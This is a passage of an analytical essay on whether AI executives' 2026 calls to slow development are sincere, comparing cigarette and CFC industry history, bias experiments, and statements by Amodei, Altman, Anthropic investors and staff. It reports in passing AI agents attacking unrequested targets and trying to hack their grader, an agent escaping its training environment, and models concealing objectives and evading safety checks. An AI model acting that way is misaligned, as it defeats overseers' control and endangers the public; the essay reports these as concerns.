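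The law also protected the industry from some regulation. *Compromise or Capitulation?* points out that it prevents states and cities from setting most product standards of their own. Before issuing a rule, the FDA must consider whether companies can technically comply and whether the rule would create demand for smuggled goods. The article argues that these requirements give companies grounds for years of lawsuits. According to *Hiding in the Shadows*, Philip Morris had already fought a Massachusetts rule on disclosing ingredients through trade associations and other businesses. The company may well have preferred one federal regulator with limited powers to 50 states with different rules.

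The benefit to the public has been mixed. The law banned misleading descriptions such as "light" and ended tobacco brands' sponsorship of sports events. But the FDA has struggled to put pictures of smoking's effects on cigarette packs. An appeals court rejected its 2011 proposal the next year, and *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* reports that lawsuits by cigarette companies were still delaying a new version in December 2022.

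It is harder to say how much Philip Morris gained, because nobody can observe what the states would have done without the law. The company may have supported FDA regulation because it wanted to reform or because it wanted protection. The text of the bill and competitors' reactions were better evidence of its motive than its statement was. The internal presentation is better evidence still, but it became public only through litigation.

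### Measuring talk across many companies

These three cases are well known partly because the companies' behaviour was surprising, so they cannot show how often corporate promises are empty. Corporate climate commitments offer a larger sample. In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, ClimateBert, to find these commitments in annual reports and judge how precise they were. They measured cheap talk as the share of commitments that were imprecise, such as "We will help protect the climate" as opposed to "we will cut our factories' emissions by 30% by 2030". A report with 20 commitments, 14 of them vague, would score 70%.

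Bingler and colleagues applied this to 14,584 reports from 2010 to 2020 by companies in the MSCI World index, which covers large firms in developed countries. Companies with more cheap talk tended to have higher emissions and a greater risk to their reputations. Only targeted engagement, in which investors press particular companies about their plans, was associated with less cheap talk, while voluntary disclosure schemes were not. The 2022 working paper stated that targeted initiatives "effectively reduce cheap talk", but the published abstract claims only an association. Investors may have chosen companies that were already becoming more precise.

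By this measure, the vague September replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis would count as cheap talk, while Anthropic's announcement of a delay of at least six weeks would not. But the measure only assesses how precise a statement is, not how sincere, since a company can announce a precise target and miss it.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like today's AI companies, the few large cigarette companies of 1969 were matching one another's spending, had little to gain from cutting back alone, and needed legal protection to cut back together. A joint AI slowdown could likewise save the labs money. But the cigarette companies' savings seem to have lasted only a few years, because the ban on broadcast advertising covered only some forms of competition. A limit on pretraining alone might have a similar result if labs moved the money into other kinds of training or into winning customers.

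Foreign competition makes AI more like CFCs than cigarettes. The cigarette ban applied to every company advertising on American television, but an American limit on AI training would not bind Chinese labs. DuPont's history suggests that the threat of domestic rules can lead a company to support an international agreement. But the CFC agreement had advantages that one on AI would lack. Fewer than half a dozen producers dominated the industry, most of them expected to profit from the substitutes, and they already had a reliable system for reporting their output. A developer can hide a training run more easily than a chemical company can hide a factory's output.

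The harm from AI is also less certain than the harm in these cases was when governments acted. The US Surgeon General had linked smoking to cancer seven years before the broadcasting ban, and by the time DuPont gave up CFCs, aircraft had measured the damaging chemistry over Antarctica. The worst dangers that AI leaders describe involve systems that do not exist yet. In this respect the labs are closer to DuPont in 1975, when a company could promise to act on proof and then argue that there was none yet. But several AI leaders are asking for limits before there is proof, which is hard to explain as a delaying tactic.

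DuPont could also sell its customers a more expensive replacement for the product it was giving up. An AI lab that slows down has mainly its existing models to sell, so its commercial case for a limit is weaker than DuPont's was. But if one lab found a method its competitors could not copy for making advanced models demonstrably safe, it would have the same reason DuPont had to ask for strict rules.

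## Experiments on how self-interest shapes sincere belief

DuPont's managers said science had persuaded them to give up CFCs. They may have believed this, but the prospect of selling a more expensive substitute may also have made the science look more convincing. The same could be true of an AI executive who calls for slower development, or who explains why the company has to keep training new models. Psychologists use the term self-serving bias for the tendency to judge evidence in one's own favor. It is harder to detect than cheap talk or a deliberate lie because a biased speaker says the same things in private.

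### One court file, two predictions

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports the best-known experiment on this bias. Pairs of law and public policy students read the same 27 pages about a real accident in Texas. One student played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000, and the other played the car driver. Each privately guessed what a judge had awarded based on the same file, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and every five minutes without one cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they failed, the driver had to pay the judge's award, which was $30,560.

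Some students learned whether they would play the motorcyclist or the driver before reading the case file, and others only after reading it and guessing the award. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, reports that when students knew their roles first, the motorcyclists expected significantly larger awards than the drivers did, and pairs were less likely to settle. The other side never saw the guesses, and accurate guesses earned money, so bluffing does not explain the gap.

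*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) used the same case with 98 business students, who all knew their roles from the start. The two sides' predictions differed by an average of $21,783, more than two-thirds of the actual award, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. Other pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their predictions differed by only $4,676, and 4% failed to settle. In the researchers' earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune. An executive's assurance that they have allowed for the company's interests is therefore weak evidence that they have. Having to write out the best case against the company's position may help them judge it more fairly.

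The effect on bargaining may be smaller than these experiments suggest. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment on laboratory computers. Participants who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in 1995, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still called the replication successful, which seems generous. They attributed the whole difference to how participants weighed each side's arguments, but weak evidence for the difference also weakens the case for that explanation.

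If self-interest does shape sincere belief, that could obstruct a coordinated slowdown. In the 1997 experiment, the two members of a pair made predictions that differed by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that did not. Leading and trailing labs benefit from different limits, and each may sincerely think the limit that suits it is fair. Failed talks between them would not prove that either had been insincere in asking for a slowdown.

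### Seeing the commission first

In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy and colleagues tested whether it matters when people learn what they stand to gain. They told some advisers about their commission before the advisers judged the products, and told others only afterwards. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia extended this work in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (2023), with experiments on more than 9,000 advisers.

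Each adviser recommended one of two products to a client. Product A had a 60% chance of paying $2. Product B had either an 80% or a 40% chance, with equal probability. The adviser saw one random draw from B. A winning draw raised B's chance of paying to 67%, which made it the better product, and a losing draw lowered it to 50%. The adviser also earned 15 cents for recommending one particular product, which was sometimes the worse one for the client.

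All advisers knew both the draw and the commission before they made a recommendation. But in a first experiment with 299 advisers, those who saw the commission first were more likely to recommend the worse product when it paid them. The order made no difference when the product that paid the commission was also the better one for the client.

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia then let advisers choose whether to see the evidence or their commission first. Of 712 people who said they worked in finance or law, 55% chose the evidence. When the choice cost money, 41% of participants from the general online sample gave up money to see the commission first, and 30% did so to see the evidence first. This suggests that some people know the order will affect them, and that some of them want to be biased.

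To check whether the advisers who chose to see the commission first were simply more selfish, the experimenters sometimes gave people the order they had not chosen. Among advisers who got their choice, those who saw the commission first recommended the product that paid it 19 to 20 percentage points more often when the commission conflicted with the evidence. This gap disappeared among advisers who did not get their choice, so the order itself had an effect. Advisers also changed their view of product B less when the draw went against their commission than when it supported it, which suggests that they partly believed their own bad advice.

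This makes it useful to ask whether an AI executive formed an opinion before or after taking the job. Someone who wrote about the dangers of AI before having any stake in it formed that opinion without a financial incentive, but their belief that their own company must stay in the race can hardly predate the company. An executive's early warnings about AI therefore deserve more trust than their later reasons for continuing to build it. Anthropic's argument that pausing alone would accomplish little is one of those later reasons, however sincerely its leaders believe it.

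People can also choose jobs that fit opinions they already hold. *Costly Financial Advice* raises this possibility for financial advisers, who often recommend actively managed funds although most academics think index funds are better for ordinary investors. People who believe in active management may be more likely to become advisers, in which case commissions did not create their belief, but their clients would still get poor advice. AI labs may attract like-minded people in the same way, so agreement among a lab's staff is weak evidence that its strategy is right, even if money has changed nobody's mind.

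LSE Management's *Removing commissions does not restore impartial advice* describes an experiment suggesting that commissions can continue to influence advisers after the payments end. A former executive who has sold all their shares may therefore still see the evidence much as they did when they owned them.

### Admitting a conflict of interest

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it, so that listeners can allow for it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this remedy with jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value to estimators, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Some estimators paired with advisers in the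 second group saw a note in large type disclosing how their adviser was paid.

Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the results for 147 students. The six jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average, in dollars | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | 15.62 | 16.79 | 16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
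| Estimator's estimate | 14.21 | 16.81 | 18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | 5.25 | 5.14 | 6.69 |

Disclosing conflicts of interest made the advice worse. Advisers with a hidden conflict gave estimates $3.32 above what they privately believed, and those with a disclosed conflict went $7.10 above. Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they hear, or because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

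Estimators corrected for only about half of the inflation in the advice. Suggestions were $7.68 higher with a disclosed conflict than with no conflict, and estimates were $3.93 higher. The average estimate of $18.14 was almost exactly right only because the inflated advice happened to offset people's tendency to undervalue the jars. Individual estimates were less accurate when the conflict was disclosed than when it was hidden. Estimators also earned less with disclosure, $1.25 a round instead of $1.59, although that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

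Most of this exaggeration was deliberate, since the advisers' private estimates were much lower than their suggestions. The private estimates, which are the better test of sincere belief, were over a dollar higher among advisers with a conflict of interest. This is what one would expect if people came to believe their own exaggerations, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The coin experiment is therefore poor evidence that money changes beliefs, though it is good evidence about how people respond to disclosure.

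Cain ran a second experiment with 261 people and four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for an average of about $190,000. Each adviser kept the same partner for four rounds and so had a reputation to protect. Advisers suggested about $204,000 when they had no conflict of interest, $236,000 when their conflict was hidden and $255,000 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions about how well disclosure works. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars and concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, but may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. They think disclosed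 conflicts remain dangerous in medicine, where most bias is unintentional. If they are right, readers who trust an AI executive's good faith are the most likely to discount the executive's claims too little.

It is widely known that AI executives profit from AI, so an executive who opens an essay by admitting this conflict tells readers little new and may gain credibility for candour. Cain cites research in which managers who volunteered bad news about future earnings seemed more credible, at least for a while. Cain also cites a survey in which patients accepted that gifts from drug companies might influence doctors in general, but few thought this was true of their own doctor. Readers who admire a particular lab may make the same exception for it.

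Even a blunt warning that a source is biased may not stop it from influencing people. In an experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced their answers, and telling students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high or low answer made no significant difference. Because it is hard to ignore a number after seeing it, a reader who wants to know how soon AI could become dangerous would benefit from writing down an estimate before reading a chief executive's.

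### From students to chief executives

Nobody has run such an experiment on the heads of AI companies. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) lists inexperienced participants and low stakes among the limitations of the court experiments. A $40,000 settlement in the 1995 case paid $4. Autor also mentions demand effects, in which participants do what they think the researchers want. These are a particular problem for the exercise in which students listed weaknesses in their own case, because the instructions told them that people in disputes often overrate their own case.

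Larger sums have not removed the bias so far. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia raised the stakes tenfold and a hundredfold, from 15 cents to as much as $15, and found no significant change in the effect of seeing the commission first. But $15 is still a small sum, and only 110 people took part at that level. An executive's shares may be worth billions, which could strengthen the bias, but executives also have reputations to lose and colleagues who may object.

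Experience does not seem to protect people either. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, whose negotiators also had self-serving ideas of what was fair. The study was not an experiment, and as Autor notes, the negotiators may have given strategic answers. Learning from experience also requires feedback. Estimators in the coin experiment did no better in the three rounds that ended with them learning the true values, though three rounds is very few. AI executives get even less feedback on their beliefs about catastrophe, since no catastrophe from advanced AI has happened yet and one may never happen.

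The experiments support the claim that having a stake in a question can bias a person's sincere judgement of it, especially when the evidence is ambiguous. They can't be used to calculate how much bias there is in a particular executive's estimate. The direction of the bias is also uncertain when a company could profit from either racing or a joint slowdown.

### The interests of critics

In the court experiments, people were randomly assigned to play the motorcyclist or the driver, and their predictions shifted towards whichever side they got. Critics of the AI companies have interests at stake too. A lab that is behind has a reason to call the leader's safety proposals a trick, and a supplier of chips or computing has a reason to think slowing is unnecessary. A pause could help or hurt Anthropic's finances, so two of its shareholders might sincerely hold opposite views on whether to pause.

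Campaigners usually have less money at stake, but a nonprofit that warns about AI needs donors and staff who think the danger is serious. If its researchers concluded that the danger was small, they would be arguing against their own jobs. So would researchers at a group that opposes regulation in general if they concluded that the danger was serious. Commentators who have predicted for years that AI will stall, or that it will kill everyone, also have reputations to defend.

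A stake need not be financial. Babcock and colleagues recount a 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students counted the fouls in a rough football game between the two schools. Each school's students saw fewer fouls by their own team than the other school's students did. Someone who owns no shares in an AI company may therefore still be biased.

Readers can ask the same questions of critics as of executives, namely what the person would lose by changing their mind and whether the opinion came before the stake. Splitting the difference between the two sides can mislead, because one side may be much further from the truth than the other. In the court case, the midpoint between a claim of $100,000 and an offer of nothing was $50,000, almost $20,000 more than the judge awarded.

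Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's results suggest that it is better to judge evidence blind when possible. Evaluators could grade safety test results before learning which company's model produced them, and legislators could decide what result would justify a limit before anyone knows which lab the limit would stop.

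## What the same companies tell the public, investors and staff

Comparing what a company tells the public, investors and staff can reveal that it tailors its message to each audience, but not that its views are biased by self-interest. Its statements can also differ because the speaker learned something between statements or because the company's position in the market changed.

### How Amodei came to call for slowing

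In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology" is "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast. Even if companies in every democratic country slowed down, he argued, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. He thought a "slight moderation" was possible at most. Under his proposal, democracies would deny authoritarian countries advanced chips for a few years and use part of the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

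By June the company had moved, and by September Amodei had too.

| 2026 | On stopping or pausing | On slowing |
|---|---|---|
| January, Amodei | "fundamentally untenable" | Substantial slowing is untenable too, but "slight moderation" is possible |
| June, Favaro and Clark for Anthropic | The world should have the option | Anthropic expects to slow if other frontier developers verifiably do |
| September, Amodei | Pacing "does not mean halting model training" | "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" |
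| November, Amodei | "both infeasible and undesirable" | The labs need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely" |

His view of stopping development hardly changed, but his view of slowing it did, though perhaps by less than the wording suggests. In January he hoped for a buffer of a few years over authoritarian countries. In September he wrote that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

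Amodei gave two reasons in September. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents, in the Hugging Face break-in, had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

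He also wrote that he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or act on their own to any great extent, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. He compared research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models a "gold mine" for research on what goes wrong.

New evidence is a credible explanation for the change. In January, Amodei saw a decent chance that "much more significant action" would eventually be justified, but only on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". The break-in was evidence of that kind, and because he had named the condition in advance, his change of position deserves more trust than if he had found a reason afterwards.

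His other arguments explain the timing less well. In January he had already written that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor without people, so progress towards that should have changed his opinion only if it came sooner or went further than he expected. He had also listed deception, blackmail and scheming among the behaviours that models had shown, so there was plenty to study then too. And Anthropic made its June appeal before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

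The January obstacles also seem to remain even if the danger is greater, since rivals and authoritarian countries could still carry on. Amodei answered with a three-step plan. First, labs would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that others could verify what the labs were doing. Second, labs in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help. Third, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did, and conceded that some of the others might be much harder. His change would also be more consistent in light of the theory of races. If governments come to fear AI more, a prisoner's dilemma can turn into a stag hunt, and an agreement that was hopeless in January may become possible.

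The political mood had also changed. In January, Amodei complained that AI's opportunities, not its risks, were driving many political decisions, and said Anthropic aimed to stay consistent as such moods came and went. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. By September, politicians were paying attention. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes "a sudden surge of public and congressional outrage" that week. Amodei's strongest call for restraint therefore came when restraint was popular, as one would expect if he were responding to the public mood.

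Anthropic's position in the market had weakened too. Mowshowitz writes that the company struggled in the third quarter compared with OpenAI, that users disliked several of its models, and that OpenAI's Astra, released nine days before Amodei's essay, was impressive. A company losing ground has an obvious reason to want its rivals to slow down. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, whom Berkowitz quotes, accused Amodei of making a case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. But Anthropic was hardly in trouble, since its revenue still grew by almost half that quarter.

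The evidence is probably the best single explanation, since it is the only one Amodei committed himself to in advance. Politics and competition may still have affected when he spoke and how strongly.

### The race to the top

Since Anthropic's founding, Amodei has used the idea of a "race to the top" to explain why his company builds a technology he says is dangerous, and he gave a full account of it in November. According to Amodei, the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so a careful company can reduce it for the whole industry. Other labs can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and its detailed risk reports help the public judge the industry. Good practices also attract talented people, which puts pressure on the labs that lose them.

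When recruits accept a job because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He wrote that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

Amodei admitted "a real tension" in this strategy. It works better if Anthropic leads, but leading also speeds up the field. People who argue that "if we stop, someone less careful wins" tend to leave out this acceleration. Amodei believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall.

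Outsiders can't easily distinguish the race to the top from ordinary commercial ambition, because both call for the best model, the most customers and the most sought-after researchers. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's actions that it has a different plan, which is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, and then resume. CA23 doubts that Anthropic would have as much as a month's lead, but also thinks the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

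In September, for example, Anthropic promised outside evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. Within hours, Altman said OpenAI would give evaluators similar access. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called it a great idea. This is how a race to the top should work, although OpenAI was also under political pressure to act, and the practice was fairly easy to copy. A harder test is whether rivals follow Anthropic when a practice reduces their revenue or slows them down, because competition discourages those practices most.

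Amodei also wrote in the November essay that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Like DuPont's 1975 pledge, this leaves the company to decide whether the condition for stopping has been met. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism about good outcomes instead of arguing for it. Lifland objects that Amodei seems to rely on a slowdown within the United States, which probably could not last long enough without a deal with China. If Lifland is right, the belief that AI can be built safely, on which both the promise and Anthropic's business depend, is much less secure than Amodei suggests.

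### Altman's change of position

Altman moved in the same direction but left a shorter written record. In 2023 he criticised the proposed pause for lacking technical detail. When lab employees published their petition in July 2026, CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reported that he supported pacing, but OpenAI itself placed the need for it "at some point in the future". By 12 September, less than seven weeks later, he was writing that "we need to pace the frontier".

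Altman told OpenAI employees that the company was open to slowing alongside other leading labs before he said so publicly. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) summarises the Bloomberg report of his remarks, dated 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay. The report mentioned growing concern about recent incidents in which models had escaped human control. On 12 September, Altman said pacing had been a primary topic inside OpenAI in recent weeks. So he was not simply echoing Amodei, and he told staff and the public the same thing, including the condition that other labs slow too. This is only modest evidence of candour, because a chief executive addressing thousands of employees has to expect leaks.

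Altman's reasons were partly about public trust. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he said on 13 September that the shift towards safety would have a cost, but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. That reason applies whether or not the danger is as great as people fear, and it suggests that public reaction influenced him somewhat.

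New evidence could also have changed his position, but the Hugging Face break-in alone cannot explain the change, because OpenAI had already disclosed it when it wrote "at some point in the future". Later incidents would have to account for the rest. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a closed training environment. OpenAI had also just released a strong model, and a company that is ahead gains from a freeze at present rankings, so it had a commercial reason to agree, just as Anthropic had one to ask. This commercial explanation predicts very little, because it fits both the company gaining ground and the company losing it.

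In the November essay, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every frontier lab should make the same commitment. In the same essay, they called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. From a commercial point of view, OpenAI argued that "competition drives progress", gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. These statements do not contradict each other, since labs can keep racing below a limit. But Constantin points out that the essay leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it and what would happen if one did not. Until someone settles those details, OpenAI can endorse limits to one audience and rapid progress to another without breaking a commitment to either.

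### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential filing on 1 June, three days before its appeal for a way to pause. From then on, potential shareholders were also reading everything it published. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recalls the long-standing charge that Anthropic engages in "doom marketing", or presenting its products as frighteningly powerful.

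Companies take a greater legal risk when they mislead people in a prospectus. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over important omissions as well as false statements, and they do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable. A false claim about what a model can do, or how many customers want it, could therefore be very expensive.

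But the same law encourages a company to list every danger it can think of. It loses very little by listing a risk that never materialises, but shareholders have grounds to sue if it omits one that does. Specific warnings also help protect its optimistic forecasts in court. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) puts the risk section at about 30% of the whole filing.

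A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence that executives take the danger seriously, because lawyers may advise a company to list a risk even if its leaders don't fear it. Suppose 95% of companies whose leaders feared a catastrophe would list the risk, and 80% of other companies would too. An observer who thought there was a 30% chance that a company's leaders were afraid should raise that estimate only to about 34% after reading the warning. Statements about what has already happened are more informative, because lawyers have no reason to invent them.

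Mowshowitz reads the filing as Anthropic's attempt to sound like a normal company. He says Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and admits that this concern exists "within our organization" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This wording is more distant than that of its CEO, Dario Amodei, who writes of "my worry", gives a period of 6 to 12 months, and has publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

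Mowshowitz's summary seems too harsh about alignment, where Anthropic's admissions were specific and damaging. The company told investors that its models increasingly do its research, including its safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work or carry over into the training of future models. It added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". Mowshowitz, who writes regularly about the possibility of AI killing everyone, may have wanted a stronger statement of the worst case than a prospectus would normally contain.

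Chakravorti criticizes Anthropic for covering the risks AI poses to its shareholders while neglecting the harm it could do to everyone else. For example, the prospectus covers rogue agents but does not mention that people lose skills when they rely on AI. Chakravorti has an interest here, having created a register of such harms. The omission is largely explained by what readers of a prospectus want to know, which is the risks to their investment.

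Anthropic also warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". This warning makes the prospectus weaker as independent confirmation of the essays. Once Amodei had written about swarms taking over the internet, leaving catastrophe out of the filing would have been dangerous for the company, whatever its lawyers believed. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI would handle the end of civilization as a risk factor, now that researchers were discussing it in public.

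In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors in its filing that it would accept outside evaluators on its own, but would otherwise slow frontier development only if the whole industry did. This matches Amodei's September plan, so the public and investors heard the same thing on this point. Five weeks after the filing, however, Anthropic announced that it had unilaterally delayed its next pretraining run. The delay was short, but it went further than investors had reason to expect.

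Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading. The timing would not be odd if the company decided on the delay after the listing, but if it had decided earlier, it would look as though it had kept unwelcome news from investors until they had bought the shares. The date of the decision would help to show whether Anthropic timed the announcement with investors in mind.

The essays and the filing differ most on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's business plan depends on it, and according to Mowshowitz, the company claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. In September Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", and in November he proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

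A company can hold both views without lying, because "we lose if we fall behind on this" applies if rivals continue, while "nobody should do this at full speed" applies if everyone obeys a limit. This is the conditional stance again. But each audience hears mainly the half that concerns it, and an investor who read only the filing could think that Anthropic wants the outcome that Amodei wants the law to prevent. The difference in audience explains the contrast much better than new evidence could, because only six weeks separate the September essay from the filing, and the trend towards automated research continued.

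Anthropic presents its commitment to safety on the cover of its prospectus, which says the company must balance buyers' financial interests against "the long-term benefit of humanity". This is an unusual statement to make to potential investors, but safety also has commercial value. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* called it central to the brand, and advised investors to check whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models.

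*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) takes the cynical view that Anthropic's talk of existential risk is marketing. The State of AI, a news site, argues more carefully that for five years the company could discuss existential risk with almost no downside, because the subject set it apart from its competitors, but that the same words in a prospectus expose it to legal liability.

A company selling shares is likely to stress the benefits of a safe reputation and say less about what it gives up to earn one. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did this. After the listing, Amodei told the public that the company had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for the sake of its mission, which investors would also have found useful to know.

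### What employees have said

Public accounts from 2026 suggest that AI companies' employees are more worried in private than their chief executives are in print. If the companies' warnings were only marketing, we would expect the opposite, because employees see models before release and hear arguments that never reach the public.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September and warned that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives". Trent quotes Coxon's claim that the people building these systems "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and estimated the chance at more than 10% within ten years, in line with Amodei's figure. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) adds that Hubinger considered current models low-risk.

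These statements are good evidence that some people at Anthropic sincerely fear what they are building, but weaker evidence that the danger is real, because the company attracts people who already have that fear. The State of AI reports that Coxon joined earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that the safety work there is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving ahead. If he is right, the company can act differently from what it says without anyone being dishonest.

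David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). Robinson's judgement carries weight because someone in his job knew both what the drafts contained and what the company published, though "broken" could refer to many things.

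On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press, October 2026). OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

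The dispute bears on Altman's promise, made four weeks earlier, to give outside evaluators the access that employees have. If Korbak's version is right, OpenAI was publicly promising openness while punishing staff for it. But the case is weak evidence about the promise if, as OpenAI says, the researchers mishandled confidential material. Both sides have strong reasons to present events as they do, but the messages to METR and the policies in force at the time could settle the matter.

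The worry later seemed to have spread. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe.

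"Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, and those who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Even so, the report fits what Anthropic had told investors about models that conceal their objectives. Staff and executives seem to agree that there is a danger but disagree about the remedy. Some employees would stop training, which Amodei calls undesirable. An executive who has signed contracts for computing has more reason than most employees to prefer the milder remedy.

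### What employees stand to gain or lose

Employees also have money at stake through their shares. A hypothetical Anthropic employee with 50,000 shares would have held $4.2 million in stock at the offer price of $83, and $6 million by 4 December, when the price had risen by about 45%. A long pause that cut the price by 30% would then cost this person $1.8 million. Potential losses of this size would make it harder for anyone to conclude that training should stop.

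Companies usually grant shares over several years, so an employee who resigns gives up those still to come. Coxon left about ten weeks before the listing. If he had to forfeit shares, his warning is more credible, especially if they were worth a lot. Current staff who criticise the company risk their jobs and future grants, so their criticism deserves more weight than their praise, which carries no such risk.

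In January, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. A founder who honors the pledge keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar their shares are worth. That weakens the personal financial motive, although a fifth of such a fortune is still enormous. It does less to weaken the wish for a high share price, because a founder who cares about the causes receiving the other 80 cents will want them to get more.

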